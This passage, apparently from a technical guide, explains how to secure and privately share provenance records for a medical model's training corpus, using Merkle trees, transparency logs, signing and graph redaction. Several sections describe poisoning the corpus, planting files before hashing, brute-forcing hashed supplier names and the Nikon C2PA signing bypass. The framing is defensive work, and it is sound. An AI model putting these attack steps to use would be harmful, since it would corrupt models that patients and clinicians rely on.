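Suppose the hospital wants to confirm that one of its documents is in the corpus unaltered. The company sends it an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash that the document's branch was paired with in each round. The hospital hashes its own document and record, combines the result with the first hash in the proof, then with the second, and so on. If the final hash matches the signed root, the document is in the corpus unaltered. The proof contains 17 hashes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes in all. A corpus of 200,000 documents would need only one more hash.

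The tree protects only the data included in its leaves, so a team that filters out poisoned text by its origin needs to include the supplier in each leaf as well as the text. Dahme, whose attack on traffic recordings worked by changing their labels, builds each leaf from the recording's identifier, its label, and hashes of the audio file and its extracted features. This would expose a label changed after the tree was built.

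### Publishing the root

Someone who controls the corpus and the company's signing key can replace the documents, build a new tree and sign its root. Anyone who kept the old root would notice, so the company should put each root somewhere it cannot quietly change. One such place is a transparency log, a public list where people add signed statements that nobody is supposed to remove. The best-known examples are the Certificate Transparency logs, where certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue to websites.

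The log is itself a Merkle tree, with the published statements as leaves in order of arrival. Its operator regularly signs the current root and the number of entries. Anyone who has kept an earlier signed root can ask for a consistency proof, another short list of hashes, which shows that the log still begins with the same entries in the same order.

A log can expose the truncation that the signature chain misses. Suppose Lindqvist removes the 250 poisoned documents, and on Monday the company publishes a statement in the log giving the corpus's root and its size, 99,750 documents. On Thursday, an attacker restores the documents and deletes Lindqvist's entry. The chain passes every check, but the corpus no longer matches Monday's root. If the attacker publishes a new root for the restored corpus, the log shows that the corpus grew by 250 documents, and an auditor can ask where the import records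 are. If the operator removed Monday's statement from the log, they could not produce a valid consistency proof for anyone who had kept the log's signed root from Monday.

This protects only the entries covered by a root the company published before the attack. If the company publishes weekly and the attacker deletes Lindqvist's entry the afternoon it was added, the log contains no trace of it. Publishing a root daily, or after every review, shortens the time in which an entry can be deleted undetected.

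People outside the company must also check the log, because if the company runs it and is the only one to check it, an insider with enough access can rebuild everything. The most useful checkers are people with something to lose from a false entry. Lindqvist can check that her removal is in the log, and the vendor can look for deliveries it never made. An outside auditor should keep signed roots and request consistency proofs. The checkers must also compare roots with each other, because a dishonest operator could keep two internally consistent versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to customers.

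Dahme suggests publishing roots to Certificate Transparency, a blockchain, or git, a version-control system. Git offers limited protection because the owner of a repository can overwrite its history, and only people with earlier copies would notice. Publishing only roots keeps the records private, although outsiders can still see when and how often the company publishes.

### Signing datasets and models in practice

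Dahme combines these tools in a design for a training pipeline. Each stage signs its output, from the raw recordings to the trained model, before the next stage uses it. The training program recomputes the Merkle root before loading any data and stops if the root doesn't match. Dahme implemented the Merkle check but gives no timings for it.

The design signs records with ML-DSA-65, a method NIST standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from the public keys of older signature methods. An attacker could save a company's signed records now, wait for such a machine and then forge records that appear to date from today. This matters for data that may stay in use for a decade or more. A log offers some protection, since a record forged in 2040 would not appear among the entries for 2026.

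The design can't eliminate all the trust that Dahme's attacks exploit, although it is meant to. Dahme's possible attackers include a compromised annotation vendor. If that vendor relabels 48 trucks as cars before the tree is built, the tree will cover the false labels, and every later check will pass.

Another approach comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body known mainly for signed photos. Its format attaches a signed manifest to a file, listing where the file came from and what went into it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the format to datasets and models. Dataset files usually have no room for an embedded manifest, so the manifest goes in a separate file. A dataset in many pieces gets a single manifest that lists each piece's address and hash. The guidance also recommends that the manifest cover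 the division into training, test and evaluation data, because an attacker can poison a model by changing that division or even the order of the examples.

With this format, the manifest of the medical model would list two ingredients, the existing model and the labelled corpus, each with its hash. If investigators later found poisoned data in the corpus, they could look for other models whose manifests listed it. However, the list of hashes is flat, so checking one document requires the whole list. Implementers should also avoid copying the sample code unchanged, because it specifies SHA-1 for one file, an older hash function for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash.

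Software developers can also sign models through Sigstore, an open-source project that records signatures in a public log. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes and signs a list of hashes covering every file in the model's folder. Anyone who downloads the model can then detect a swapped file and see which account signed the release. The signature contains no information about the training data unless the publisher adds it.

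### Valid signatures on false statements

The main objection to these methods is that a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. C2PA sometimes overlooks this difference in its guidance. For example, it claims that a valid signature traceable to the sensor that captured the data gives assurance that nobody is using it to extract or reverse-engineer a model.

Nikon soon ran into this problem with the Z6III, a camera to which it added C2PA signing in August 2025. Photographers applied for a certificate, which an outside vendor issued, and loaded it onto the camera through Nikon's online service. The camera then signed its photos. Nikon (2025) announced that users could now prove they had taken a photo with a Nikon camera.

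By early September, Adam Horshack, a member of the photography forum DPReview, had found a way around it. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he used the camera's multiple-exposure function, which overlays several shots in one image. The camera combined an unsigned picture with a signed one and signed the result. Horshack used a photo of a screenshot, and a later demonstration produced an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture with a valid Nikon signature. The method didn't require breaking the cryptography or stealing a key, because the camera itself signed an image it had not captured.

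Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Its notice, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), confirmed an issue but did not describe it. Nikon later revoked the certificates, but this only partly worked. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras with a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's service. Online validation tools also kept accepting photos from cameras with revoked certificates. C2PA's software includes code to check for revocation, but standard validation doesn't use it.

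Nikon's instructions for the feature, *New Setup Menu Item*, partly acknowledge the problem by saying that a camera that stays offline after its certificate is revoked still displays the certificate as valid. They also say that nobody can view the provenance information after that, but this can be true only for tools that check for revocation.

### Getting closer to the truth

Designers could move provenance capture into hardware that users cannot tamper with. Alam and Wang describe systems in which Linux hashes each program before running it, and the recorder accepts or rejects the program's statements based on that hash. They want the capture mechanism to be tamperproof, to observe every data access and to be small enough for people to verify. On the company's import server, a security chip could attest that an unmodified copy of the import script had filled in the supplier field from the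 network connection, so an employee could no longer type in "web crawl" by hand.

But this helps little when the approved software has a flaw, as the Z6III's did. Horshack used a built-in function, so an attestation that the camera was running Nikon's own firmware would have passed. Sony also tries to check the scene. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* describes a subscription that tests whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject, which should make it harder to pass off a photo of a screen as real. Medical articles have no comparable test. Hardware can attest that the text came from the vendor's server, but not that the doses in it are right.

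Provenance records are harder to falsify when two independent systems record the same event. If the import script and a separate network monitor both record the delivery of batch 17 and sign with different keys, a false entry requires control of both. Hasan and colleagues make a similar point about cattle, where a convincing false history would require many different parties to cooperate. Even with different keys, the second signature adds almost nothing if the same administrator manages both machines or the monitor copies its data from the script.

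The company can catch a false origin recorded at capture, even without a second witness, by comparing its records with the supplier's. Vendor V's invoices list 30 deliveries of 500 documents each. If Kessler recorded batch 17 as part of the web crawl, the company's records would show only 29. If the vendor also signs a list of hashes for each batch, the company can check whether the documents changed in transit. If the crawl came from Common Crawl, the company can also look up its pages in the public index. Every genuine page has an entry there, but the documents in batch 17 would have none unless the attacker had also posted them online. These checks don't expose a vendor who poisons its own documents and invoices for them honestly, but the recorded origin is then true, so the company can remove everything from that vendor.

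Revoking a key deals with a different problem, theft. The issuer announces that the key is no longer valid, and everyone who checks signatures must consult the announcement. It is harder to decide which earlier signatures to trust. Suppose Vendor V discovers that somebody stole its key between batches 16 and 17. The company can keep the first 16 batches and quarantine the other 14, which hold 7,000 documents, or 7% of the corpus. But it has to know when each signature was made, and the thief can write any date into a forged record.

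A signature's date has to come from a source other than the signer, because a thief with the signing key can backdate signatures. Canon planned to launch a signing system for news organisations in May 2026 that adds timestamps from outside authorities. The signed capture time comes from the camera's own clock, and Canon does not guarantee it. For a training corpus, a log entry serves the same purpose as an outside timestamp. If a batch's signature was in the log before the key was stolen, the thief cannot have made it. An outside timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain date, so it exposes backdating but not a signer who holds back an old record and submits it later. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the need for revocation because a stolen key soon becomes useless, but a thief who gets into the signer's account can obtain a new certificate.

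### A verification routine

The training team should run these checks before each training run, using a signed log root that somebody outside the team has kept.

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Request a consistency proof from the kept log root to the current one | Someone has rewritten or shortened the log, or its operator shows different versions to different people. Don't rely on the log until this is resolved. |
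| Rebuild the Merkle tree and compare its root with the latest published one | Since publication, someone has changed, added, removed or reordered documents or records. |
| Verify every signature in each chain, with the previous checksum | If the entry itself has changed, someone edited it without the key. If the entry looks intact, someone has re-signed, removed or inserted an entry just before it. |
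| Check that each key was valid at the time the log gives for the signature | The record may be genuine, but a thief could have made it. Quarantine the data and ask the supposed signer. |
| Hash the data and compare with the last entry in its chain | The data changed without a record, or the chain belongs to other data. |
| Compare suppliers, document counts and hashes with delivery notes, invoices and server logs | Someone recorded a false origin or left out a delivery, or the supplier's own records are wrong. |

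When the Merkle root doesn't match, a team that has kept the old tree can find an altered document in 17 steps by comparing the two trees from the top and following the branch where the hashes differ. If a document is missing, all the later ones shift, so the team should compare lists of document identifiers instead. A failing disk or a careless file conversion produces the same mismatch as an attack. The team should restore the data from a backup that matches the published root, and then find out who or what changed the file.

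## What provenance records reveal to the people who read them

Anyone who checks the medical corpus's provenance needs a copy of the records. Handing out more copies makes tampering easier to catch, because an attacker is unlikely to alter them all. But it also lets more people learn things that the company, its staff or its suppliers would rather keep private.

### Why data and provenance need different rules

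*Securing Provenance* (Braun, Shinnar and Seltzer, 2008) pointed out that a piece of data and its provenance can need different protection. Employees can usually read their own performance reviews, but their managers don't tell them which colleagues contributed. *Towards Semantics for Provenance Security* (Chong, 2009) gives the example of academic peer review, in which authors read the reviews but typically don't learn who wrote them. With a recommendation letter, the data is kept secret rather than its provenance. A university applicant often chooses the referee and may even post the sealed envelope, but can't read the letter.

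Both situations occur in the medical corpus. The company could publish some of the hospital's documents as samples, without patients' names, but it has promised not to identify the hospital. It could name Vendor V on its website, but Vendor V sells its texts and would object if the company gave them away.

Giving each record the same access rules as the document it describes would expose the hospital and hide the vendor. Separate permissions for the records would fix that, but Braun and colleagues thought this approach had problems too. File permissions apply to one item at a time, but a provenance graph also contains links, and anyone who sees a link learns something about both items it connects. Suppose everybody knows that the hospital works with the company and that the medical model exists, and the only secret is that the hospital's documents went into the model. To protect that secret,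 the company needs a rule about a path through the graph, which ordinary file permissions can't express.

Folder-style permissions don't solve the problem either. A file can take its permissions from the folder that contains it, but an item in a provenance graph can have many parents, and the deduplicated corpus has 32. An engineer could turn the graph into a tree by copying every item that has more than one path leading to it, but the number of copies can grow quickly. If one step splits a collection in two and the next rejoins the halves, there are two paths back to the original. After 20 such rounds there are 2²⁰ paths, so the tree would need more than a million copies of the first item, and their permissions would all have to match.

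Software also tends to write provenance records in the background. Nobody decides who may read record 0017 when the import script creates it, so access depends on the default setting.

### Data, steps and structure

A workflow is a series of processing steps, such as import, deduplication and labelling. *On Provenance and Privacy* (Davidson, Khanna and colleagues, 2011) identifies three things that a workflow's provenance can expose: the data passed between steps, what a particular step does, and how the steps connect. The paper calls the corresponding protections data privacy, module privacy (a module is one step) and structural privacy. Its example is a program that predicts illness. One step uses a patient's genetic variants and ethnicity to list disorders the patient is susceptible to, and another refines the list using lifestyle, family history and symptoms.

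The list of disorders needs data privacy, and so do the hospital documents in the medical corpus from before the import script removed the patients' names. A company that keeps every intermediate version so that others can reproduce its work will keep these documents too. Blocking access to them may not be enough, because readers can sometimes recover a hidden value from a visible one by running or reversing a publicly known step. For example, if the company hid one of the hospital's spreadsheets but showed a complete plain-text conversion of it, readers could still see its contents.

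Module privacy would protect the labelling contractor's method of rating documents for reliability. Someone who can see the documents before and after labelling has up to 100,000 examples of how the method rates them. If two copies of a guideline differ only in their year and receive different ratings, the method probably takes dates into account. With enough examples, a competitor could train a model to imitate the contractor's ratings without reading its instructions.

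Davidson, Khanna and colleagues (2010), in *Privacy Issues in Scientific Workflow Provenance*, show how records can reveal what a module does, using one that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Records of two runs, one for each input, reveal everything it does. A labelling method has far too many possible inputs to be recorded completely, so an imitation would only be approximate. The company can protect module privacy without hiding the ratings, as long as readers can't match them to the documents.

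Structural privacy concerns whether one thing contributed to another. In the illness program, the owner might want to conceal whether lifestyle affected the list of disorders. In the medical corpus, anyone with the graph can see whether the company trained the model on the hospital's documents or held them back to test it. The order of the steps may also be a trade secret. The 2010 paper describes a workflow that identifies the functions of proteins. Its creator might be willing to name the three modules but not their order, because the order affects how efficiently the workflow runs.

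### What each field gives away

Record 0017, which documents the import of the vendor's seventeenth batch, contains no medical text. Suppose the company's software had also recorded the number of documents and the network address and port of the vendor's server, as an automatic capture tool might. The table lists what outsiders could learn from each field. The last column covers the equivalent record for the hospital, since Vendor V never asked for anonymity.

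| Field | Use to an intruder | Use to a competitor | Clue to the hospital's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: mkessler | Half of a login, a person to deceive, and a pattern for guessing colleagues' user names | Whom to recruit | The employee who deals with the hospital |
| Host: ingest-02 | A machine that accepts files from outside; there is probably an ingest-01 | Little | Little, unless the machine handles only one source |
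| Server address and port: 203.0.113.40, port 22 | Where to connect; port 22 usually means remote login or file transfer | Where the vendor hosts its files | Public registers often name the organisation that holds an address |
| Source folder: /outgoing/clinical/batch-17 | Where to plant files before the company hashes them | Which of the vendor's products the company bought | Folder names containing a ward, department or town |
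| Storage location: /corpora/med/raw/vendor/batch-17 | Where to steal or alter data, and the likely location of other batches | How the company organises its data | A folder named after the hospital |
| Software: import script 2.3.1, Python 3.12 | Known flaws to try | Which tools the company uses | A converter for one brand of patient-record system |
| Parameters: convert to plain text; remove patient names | What the import does not filter out | Part of the company's cleaning method | Removing patient names suggests a healthcare provider |
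| Supplier: Vendor V | Whom to hack or impersonate | Where to buy similar data | The name itself |
| Time: 3 March 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:16:52 UTC | When files arrive and staff are at work | When the project started and how fast it is growing | A date that matches a public event |
| Documents: 500 | How many poisoned documents would look normal | How much data the company bought | A total that matches a figure in the hospital's own reports |
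| Hashes | Confirmation that a stolen copy is genuine | Whether the competitor already owns the same files | A way to test guesses |

Many of these details are harmless individually, but an intruder gains more by combining them, especially across several records. Suppose someone reads the first 17 vendor records and sees that deliveries arrive on Tuesdays shortly after nine. The next batch will probably be in a folder called batch-18, and the company will not hash it until it arrives. An intruder with access to the vendor's server could add poisoned documents on Monday night, and the company would then record them with the correct supplier and a valid hash.

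A competitor would be more interested in quantities. Thirty records of 500 documents each add up to 15,000 documents, so if the vendor's list price were $2 a document, the competitor could estimate that the company had paid $30,000. The competitor could also learn from the parameters which cleaning steps the company thought worth running.

A reader may need only one carelessly completed field to identify a source. *Data provenance in security and privacy* (Pan, Stakhanova and Ray, 2023) distinguishes the confidentiality of provenance information from the privacy of whoever supplied it. A company can encrypt the location data in a record and still expose the device that collected the data. It could also encrypt a hospital's documents and leave the supplier field blank, yet reveal the source by storing the files in a folder named after the hospital.

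### Working out what is missing

Deleting the hospital's node from the graph before outsiders see it can still leave evidence of the hospital in the neighbouring nodes. If the company advertises a corpus of 100,000 documents and the visible deliveries add up to 95,000, readers know that a hidden source supplied the other 5,000. If the import activity is still there and one of its parameters is "remove patient names", they can probably also tell what kind of source it was.

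Braun and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a performance review. If an employee called Cathy is told that four people contributed, and she has exactly four coworkers, she can work out who they were. They suggest telling her only that at least three people took part. Even the date of the review could help her identify them, because some of her coworkers may have been away or not yet hired.

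Readers can rule out more possible sources by combining dates with other clues. Suppose 6,000 hospitals could have supplied the documents. The conversion software named in the record works with a patient-record system that a quarter of them use, and one in 100 announced a data-sharing agreement in the month of the import. If these two facts are unrelated, about 15 hospitals fit both, few enough for a journalist to phone in a day.

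Readers can also infer a hidden result from the steps that followed it. Suppose that, under its published procedure, the company brings in a reviewer only when the pharmacist's spot check finds wrong doses. Encrypting the pharmacist's result would then do little to hide it, because anyone who sees that a reviewer took part knows the batch failed the check.

Chong gives a more formal version. A short program combines one secret value with either a second or a third, depending on a public value. To hide which of the last two affected the result, the owner removes both from the trace, the record of how the program ran. But the trace still shows which branch the program took, and a reader who knows the program can infer which value it used. No redacted trace of this program can hide that, because even if the owner also removes the branch, the reader can see the public value that determined it.

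Chong therefore proposes a stricter test than checking that the secret items are absent. For each item whose involvement is secret, the visible information must be consistent both with a run in which the item affected the result and with one in which it did not. After seeing everything the company disclosed, readers would still have to find it plausible that the hospital had supplied nothing.

Search tools can leak hidden fields too. Davidson, Khanna and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Privacy in Provenance-Aware Workflow Systems*, note that search engines often rank a result higher the more times it contains the search term. Someone searching a data catalogue for a hospital's name might learn from the ranking that the name appears in fields they can't open.

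### Guessing a hashed name

Replacing the hospital's name with its hash looks safer than deleting it. The company can still tell which records belong to the same supplier, and nobody can run SHA-256 backwards to get the name. But readers don't need to. They can hash every plausible name and look for a match:

1. Download a directory of the 6,000 hospitals that could have supplied the documents.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each name.
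3. Compare the 6,000 results with the hash in the record.

An ordinary laptop can compute more than a million such hashes a second, so the search takes less than a hundredth of a second. A match identifies the name for practical purposes, because the probability that any wrong name produces the same hash is about 6,000 in 2²⁵⁶, or 5 in 10⁷⁴. The attack may fail at first if the company spelled the name differently from the directory. Trying 20 spellings of each name would require 120,000 hashes, which would still take well under a second.

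The length of the hash gives no protection here, because an attacker has to try only the 6,000 possible names, not all 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. Hashing the name together with the import date doesn't help if the date is visible in the record. Adding a secret four-digit supplier code would increase the number of combinations to 60 million, but the laptop could try them all in a minute. The remedy is a commitment, which hashes the name together with a random number too long to guess.

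A reader who never guesses the name can still see which other records contain the same hash and so came from the same hospital. If two companies hash supplier names this way, the reader can also see which suppliers they share.

Document hashes have the same weakness when the documents are predictable. Suppose the hospital's standard test letter varies only in the patient's date of birth and a positive or negative result. A century of birth dates and two results give about 73,000 possible letters. If the company published a hash of each document, someone who knew the exact wording could hash all the possible letters and find out which were in the corpus. Someone who also knew a patient's date of birth would need to try only two letters, although another patient with the same date of birth could produce a false match. Most clinical notes are too varied to guess this way, and a guess with one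 extra space would produce a different hash.

Sigstore acknowledged in a 2022 post on privacy that its public log can reveal which file someone signed. Many entries contain only a hash, a signature and a public key, but an observer who knows that the signed file is one of 100 in a software package can hash all 100, find the match and link the signer to the file.

### Documented exposures

The real cases closest to a leak of training-data provenance involve experiment trackers, servers where teams record the settings, data and results of training runs. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reported that a security researcher had found thousands of machine-learning tools open to anybody on the internet, some belonging to large tech companies. The researcher said the exposed data could include training datasets, hyperparameters (the settings for a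 training run) and sometimes raw data. The figure counts exposed tools and doesn't measure how many datasets anyone copied.

Putting a tracker behind a login doesn't always protect it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists a flaw in MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, that let people without an account read any file on the server. Shodan's *CVE-2025-15381* describes another flaw, which let any logged-in user read traces from experiments they had no permission to see and add assessments to those traces, allowing both leakage and tampering.

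In 2026, the security company CrowdSec tracked attempts to exploit a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login on MLflow servers. It concluded that the attackers were choosing their targets rather than trying every address on the internet. Activity stayed low for two weeks, then jumped to the highest level CrowdSec had recorded for this flaw. These are the vendor's own measurements of attempted attacks, and they don't show that anyone stole provenance records. There seems to be no well-documented public case of an exposed data catalogue, a server where a company lists its datasets and their suppliers.

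Sigstore's log exposes information by design. By default, it publishes the email address of anyone who signs by logging in with an existing account, even if the site that hosts the account keeps the address private. The privacy post reports that a search for its author's own address returned 112 entries. According to Sigstore's documentation, the identity can also be a service account or an automated workflow. Most of these entries are for software, so they are only an analogy for training data. But if Kessler signed batch 17 this way, Kessler's email address would be on a permanent public list, next to the time of signing and a hash of the batch.

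Certificate Transparency is a more distant analogy. Its logs contain website certificates and no training data, but they do contain host names and dates, as record 0017 does. Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched the names in these certificates and found much that the site owners probably didn't mean to publish:

- More than 130,000 user names came from just seven websites, which used them as part of their web addresses.
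- An IBM database service had turned its users' email addresses into host names. The researchers recovered 5,861 addresses, almost half of which belonged to IBM's own staff.
- Host names created by a Microsoft security product identified over 4,000 of its customers, including the retailer GameStop.
- The television company Discovery obtained a certificate containing "samsungtv" in October 2017, eight months before it released its app for Samsung televisions.

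Several of the seven websites requested a new certificate for each user, so Roberts and Levin could use the dates alone to plot how fast the sites were growing. A competitor could do the same with the import times in the medical corpus.

### Whether attackers know it already

One reasonable objection is that attackers could learn most of this without the provenance records. They can scan the internet for open ports, look up staff on professional networks and guess host names. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used eleven kinds of public source, including certificate logs, code repositories and internet-wide scans, to find servers that connect AI assistants to outside tools. Records also go out of date. In that study, 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared by the next, 72 hours later. On this view, a company should focus on fixing flaws and protecting accounts, since hiding the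 name of a vulnerable machine doesn't make the machine less vulnerable.

This has some merit. Chong assumes that readers already know the program, and calls it potentially dangerous to assume otherwise. If the company's security depends on nobody knowing that ingest-02 exists, that dependence is a bigger problem than the records.

However, evidence from Certificate Transparency suggests that publishing such details does make a difference. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, created 11 web addresses with random 12-character names that nobody could plausibly guess, and disclosed them only by obtaining certificates. The first lookups came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the names appeared in the logs. Some came from companies that collect security data, but one machine, on a network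 known for ignoring abuse complaints, went on to scan 30 ports, probably with malicious intent.

Names in the logs also helped the researchers guess other names. They took common labels from certificates, such as "mail" or "dev", combined them with known domains and tested 210.7 million new addresses. About 18.8 million existed, and 17.7 million of those were missing from a large public list. By comparison, only 16 of the 101,000 labels supplied with a popular guessing tool appeared in any logged certificate. An intruder could similarly learn a company's naming habits from a few hundred provenance records.

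A scan from outside the company's network also can't find some of the details in a record, such as the folder /corpora/med/raw, the import script's parameters and the user who ran the script. An attacker might piece some of this together from job advertisements and leaked passwords, but record 0017 has it all in one place, already linked to a supplier and a date.

The objection is weakest for the hospital's name, because the company can move a server or change a password after a leak but can't change the hospital's identity. Deleting the original record might not help either, since Certificate Transparency logs still contain what appear to be user names from websites that have since gone offline.

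## Redacting a provenance record without making it misleading

The company can't take back the hospital's name once outsiders have read it, so it has to decide beforehand what each reader will see. A view is the redacted version of a provenance graph that a particular reader receives. Suppose the company sells the medical corpus to a second developer, who wants to know where the documents came from. If the company deletes everything sensitive from the records, the buyer can't trace a bad document to the delivery it arrived in, and if the company carelessly makes the details vaguer, the buyer may trace it to the wrong one.

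### What a view must hide and what it must show

*An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization* (Cheney and Perera, 2014) compared seven ways of producing such views. Typically, the owner of the records writes an obfuscation policy, which lists what the view must hide, and sometimes a disclosure policy, which lists what must stay visible. Cheney had earlier defined both goals in terms of questions a reader might ask. A view hides the answer to a question if the reader can't work it out from the view. It discloses the answer if any two histories with different answers produce different views, so the reader can tell them apart.

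The company wants to hide from the buyer which hospital supplied documents but show which documents arrived together, and one view of the record can do both. Some other combinations are impossible. For example, the company can't hide how many documents the hospital supplied while showing the total and the number from every other source, because the buyer could find the hospital's number by subtraction.

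### Real dependencies and false ones

In a provenance graph, one item depends on another if a path of links leads from the first back to the second. Dependencies carry over from step to step, so if the medical model depends on the corpus and the corpus depends on batch 17, the model also depends on batch 17.

A redacted view of a provenance record preserves dependencies if it shows every real dependency, and reflects them if it shows only real ones. If the view merges several nodes into one, a dependency on the merged node counts as real when at least one of the original nodes had it.

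The following part of the medical corpus's graph has two deliveries, each with its own import. As usual, the arrows point back towards the origin.

```
stored batch 17        →  import A  →  vendor's batch 17
stored hospital files  →  import B  →  hospital's files
```

Suppose the company doesn't want the buyer to know that it handles the hospital's files differently, so it merges the two imports:

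```
stored batch 17        →            →  vendor's batch 17
                          import
stored hospital files  →            →  hospital's files
```

The view keeps both real dependencies but adds two false ones, from stored batch 17 to the hospital's files and from the stored hospital files to the vendor's batch. It therefore preserves dependencies without reflecting them, and a buyer who found poison in stored batch 17 would have to suspect the hospital too.

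Deleting nodes has the opposite effect, because it removes true information without adding anything false. If the company removed import A and its links, stored batch 17 would have no recorded origin in the view.

Davidson and colleagues considered two ways to redact their workflow for predicting illness. They wanted to hide that the output of one step, which reformats articles, contributes to another, which updates a private database. Deleting the link between the two steps also hid an earlier step's contribution to the database update, which was not secret. Merging the two steps kept every other real connection but made another pair of steps look connected when they were not. They suggested measuring the damage by counting the pairs of steps that should be public but that the redacted view gets wrong, either by hiding a real connection or by showing a false one.

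Some techniques for anonymising social networks add and remove links at random. *ProvAbs* (Missier, Bryans and colleagues, 2014) points out that this doesn't work for provenance, because every added link is a false claim about where something came from.

### Merging nodes

ZOOM, a system by Biton, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson, lets the user merge steps in the description of a procedure and then derives a matching view of every run. The company could group text conversion and the removal of patient names under "import", and every delivery would then show a single import step. ZOOM's designers mainly wanted to spare users uninteresting detail, not to protect secrets. Cheney and Perera found that only ZOOM, of the seven systems, relates a view of the records to a view of the program that produced them. They doubted that it would work for procedures with complicated branching, or where several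 groups share a step.

ProvAbs works directly on PROV graphs, so it doesn't need a description of the procedure. The owner's policy gives each node a sensitivity score, and each recipient has a clearance level. The software merges the nodes whose sensitivity exceeds the recipient's clearance:

1. If a path leaves the chosen nodes and later returns to them, add the nodes along it.
2. Decide whether the merged node will be an entity or an activity, and add all neighbouring nodes of that type.
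3. Replace the whole group with one new node and reattach the links from outside.

Suppose the company wants to merge batch 17 as delivered with batch 17 as stored. If the software merged only those two nodes, the graph would contain a loop, because the import between them would both use the merged node and generate it. The software therefore adds the import to the group, which removes the loop but also hides the import from the buyer, even though the company had not asked to hide it.

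Missier and colleagues claim that this method introduces no new relations, because every link in the view corresponds to a link in the original. Cheney and Perera reply that this is correct only if dependencies don't carry over from one link to the next. For example, the view with the two imports merged shows a single import that used the hospital's files and generated stored batch 17. Each of these links matches a real one, but a reader who combines them will wrongly conclude that batch 17 came from the hospital's files.

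Four of the five people behind ProvAbs later found a way to avoid this. In *Access control and view generation for provenance graphs*, Danger, Curcin and colleagues (2015) divide the nodes to be hidden into groups that are safe to merge. For each hidden node, their software lists the nearest visible nodes it came from and the nearest that came from it. A group is safe if one node's two lists include everything in the other nodes' lists.

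| Hidden node | Nearest visible origins | Nearest visible results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1, 2 |
| D | none | 1 |
| E | 5 | 1, 3 |

Merging A with B would falsely suggest that item 2 came from item 5. The software instead merges A with D and B with C. It leaves E in a group of its own, which removes E's name but keeps its links. The rule would also stop the company from merging its two imports, since neither import's lists include the other's.

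### Deleting nodes and adding stand-ins

Ordinary access control hides a node together with its links, so the reader can't trace anything that connects through it. *Surrogate Parenthood* (Blaustein, Chapman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an emergency treatment plan for a disease outbreak. A responder is allowed to read the plan and many of the documents that went into it, but not the planning process in between. Earlier systems would have shown the responder none of the plan's provenance.

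They proposed replacing the hidden parts with surrogates. A surrogate node is a less detailed version of the original, such as "a trusted law enforcement source" in place of a record of court-approved surveillance by a named agency. A surrogate edge is a direct link that stands for a longer path through hidden nodes. In the medical corpus, a node called "healthcare provider" could replace the hospital, and the buyer could still trace the corpus back to that node.

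The people responsible for the two ends of a link each mark their end as visible, hidden or replaceable. The software keeps a link if both ends are visible and drops it if either is hidden. If neither end is hidden but at least one is replaceable, the software uses the link to work out surrogate edges. Every path in the resulting view stands for a real path, so the view shows no false dependencies. It may omit real ones, because anyone can hide their end of a link and break a path.

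Blaustein's team compared surrogate edges with simple deletion on 50 artificial graphs of 200 nodes each, protecting 10% to 90% of the links. Surrogate edges preserved more of the real connections and, by the team's own measure, made the hidden links harder to guess. Producing a view took about 10 milliseconds. In small test graphs, surrogate edges made no difference for two of the seven shapes, in one case because there was nothing further along the path to link to. The team did not test surrogate nodes, because the value of those nodes depends on the subject. Cheney and Perera also note that the paper gives no proofs for its theorems, which makes it hard to assess the claim that the method produces the most informative view possible.

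The software can't check whether a stand-in is vague enough. If the company wrote "children's hospital in the north-east" as the stand-in, the view would satisfy every rule about paths and still identify the supplier.

### Rewriting rules and declared policies

Cadenhead, Khadilkar and colleagues use rules to edit a provenance graph. A query first finds the sensitive region. A rule then replaces any part of that region that matches a pattern, and specifies how to connect the replacement to the rest of the graph. In one example, a rule merges a heart operation and the surgeon who performed it into a single anonymous node.

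This approach is flexible, but Cheney and Perera found two problems. The new node stands for both a person and a procedure, so the graph can end up with links that its format does not allow. The policy also applies only to the region the query found. For example, a rule that hides the hospital's name in the supplier field of its import record would leave the name in a folder path elsewhere in the graph.

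*ProPub* (Dey, Zinn and Ludäscher, 2011) lets the owner state what to publish and what to hide, anonymise or merge, and set general policies such as a ban on false dependencies. These are all logical rules, so the software can check them against each other. If the company asked to delete the hospital's node but keep every source of the corpus visible, ProPub would report a conflict. It ranks the conflicting requests and tries to repair the view automatically, or the owner can withdraw one.

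ProPub can therefore guarantee that the final view has the properties that remain after this process, but these may differ from what the owner first wanted. Missier and colleagues point out that its repairs sometimes bring back nodes the user had asked to remove. ProPub reports which requirements it dropped, so the buyer could find out if it had tolerated a false dependency to merge some nodes.

| Approach | Does every real dependency survive? | Is every dependency shown real? | Main weakness |
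|---|---|---|---|
| ZOOM | Yes | Not always | Suits only simple procedures |
| ProvAbs | Yes | Not always | Can hide more than the owner chose |
| Danger and colleagues | Yes, among the visible nodes | Yes, among the visible nodes | May allow little merging |
| Surrogates | Not always | Yes | Depends on well-written stand-ins |
| Cadenhead's rules | Yes, when they merge nodes | Not always | Misses the same secret elsewhere in the graph |
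| ProPub | If the final policy requires it | If the final policy requires it | May be unable to satisfy every request |

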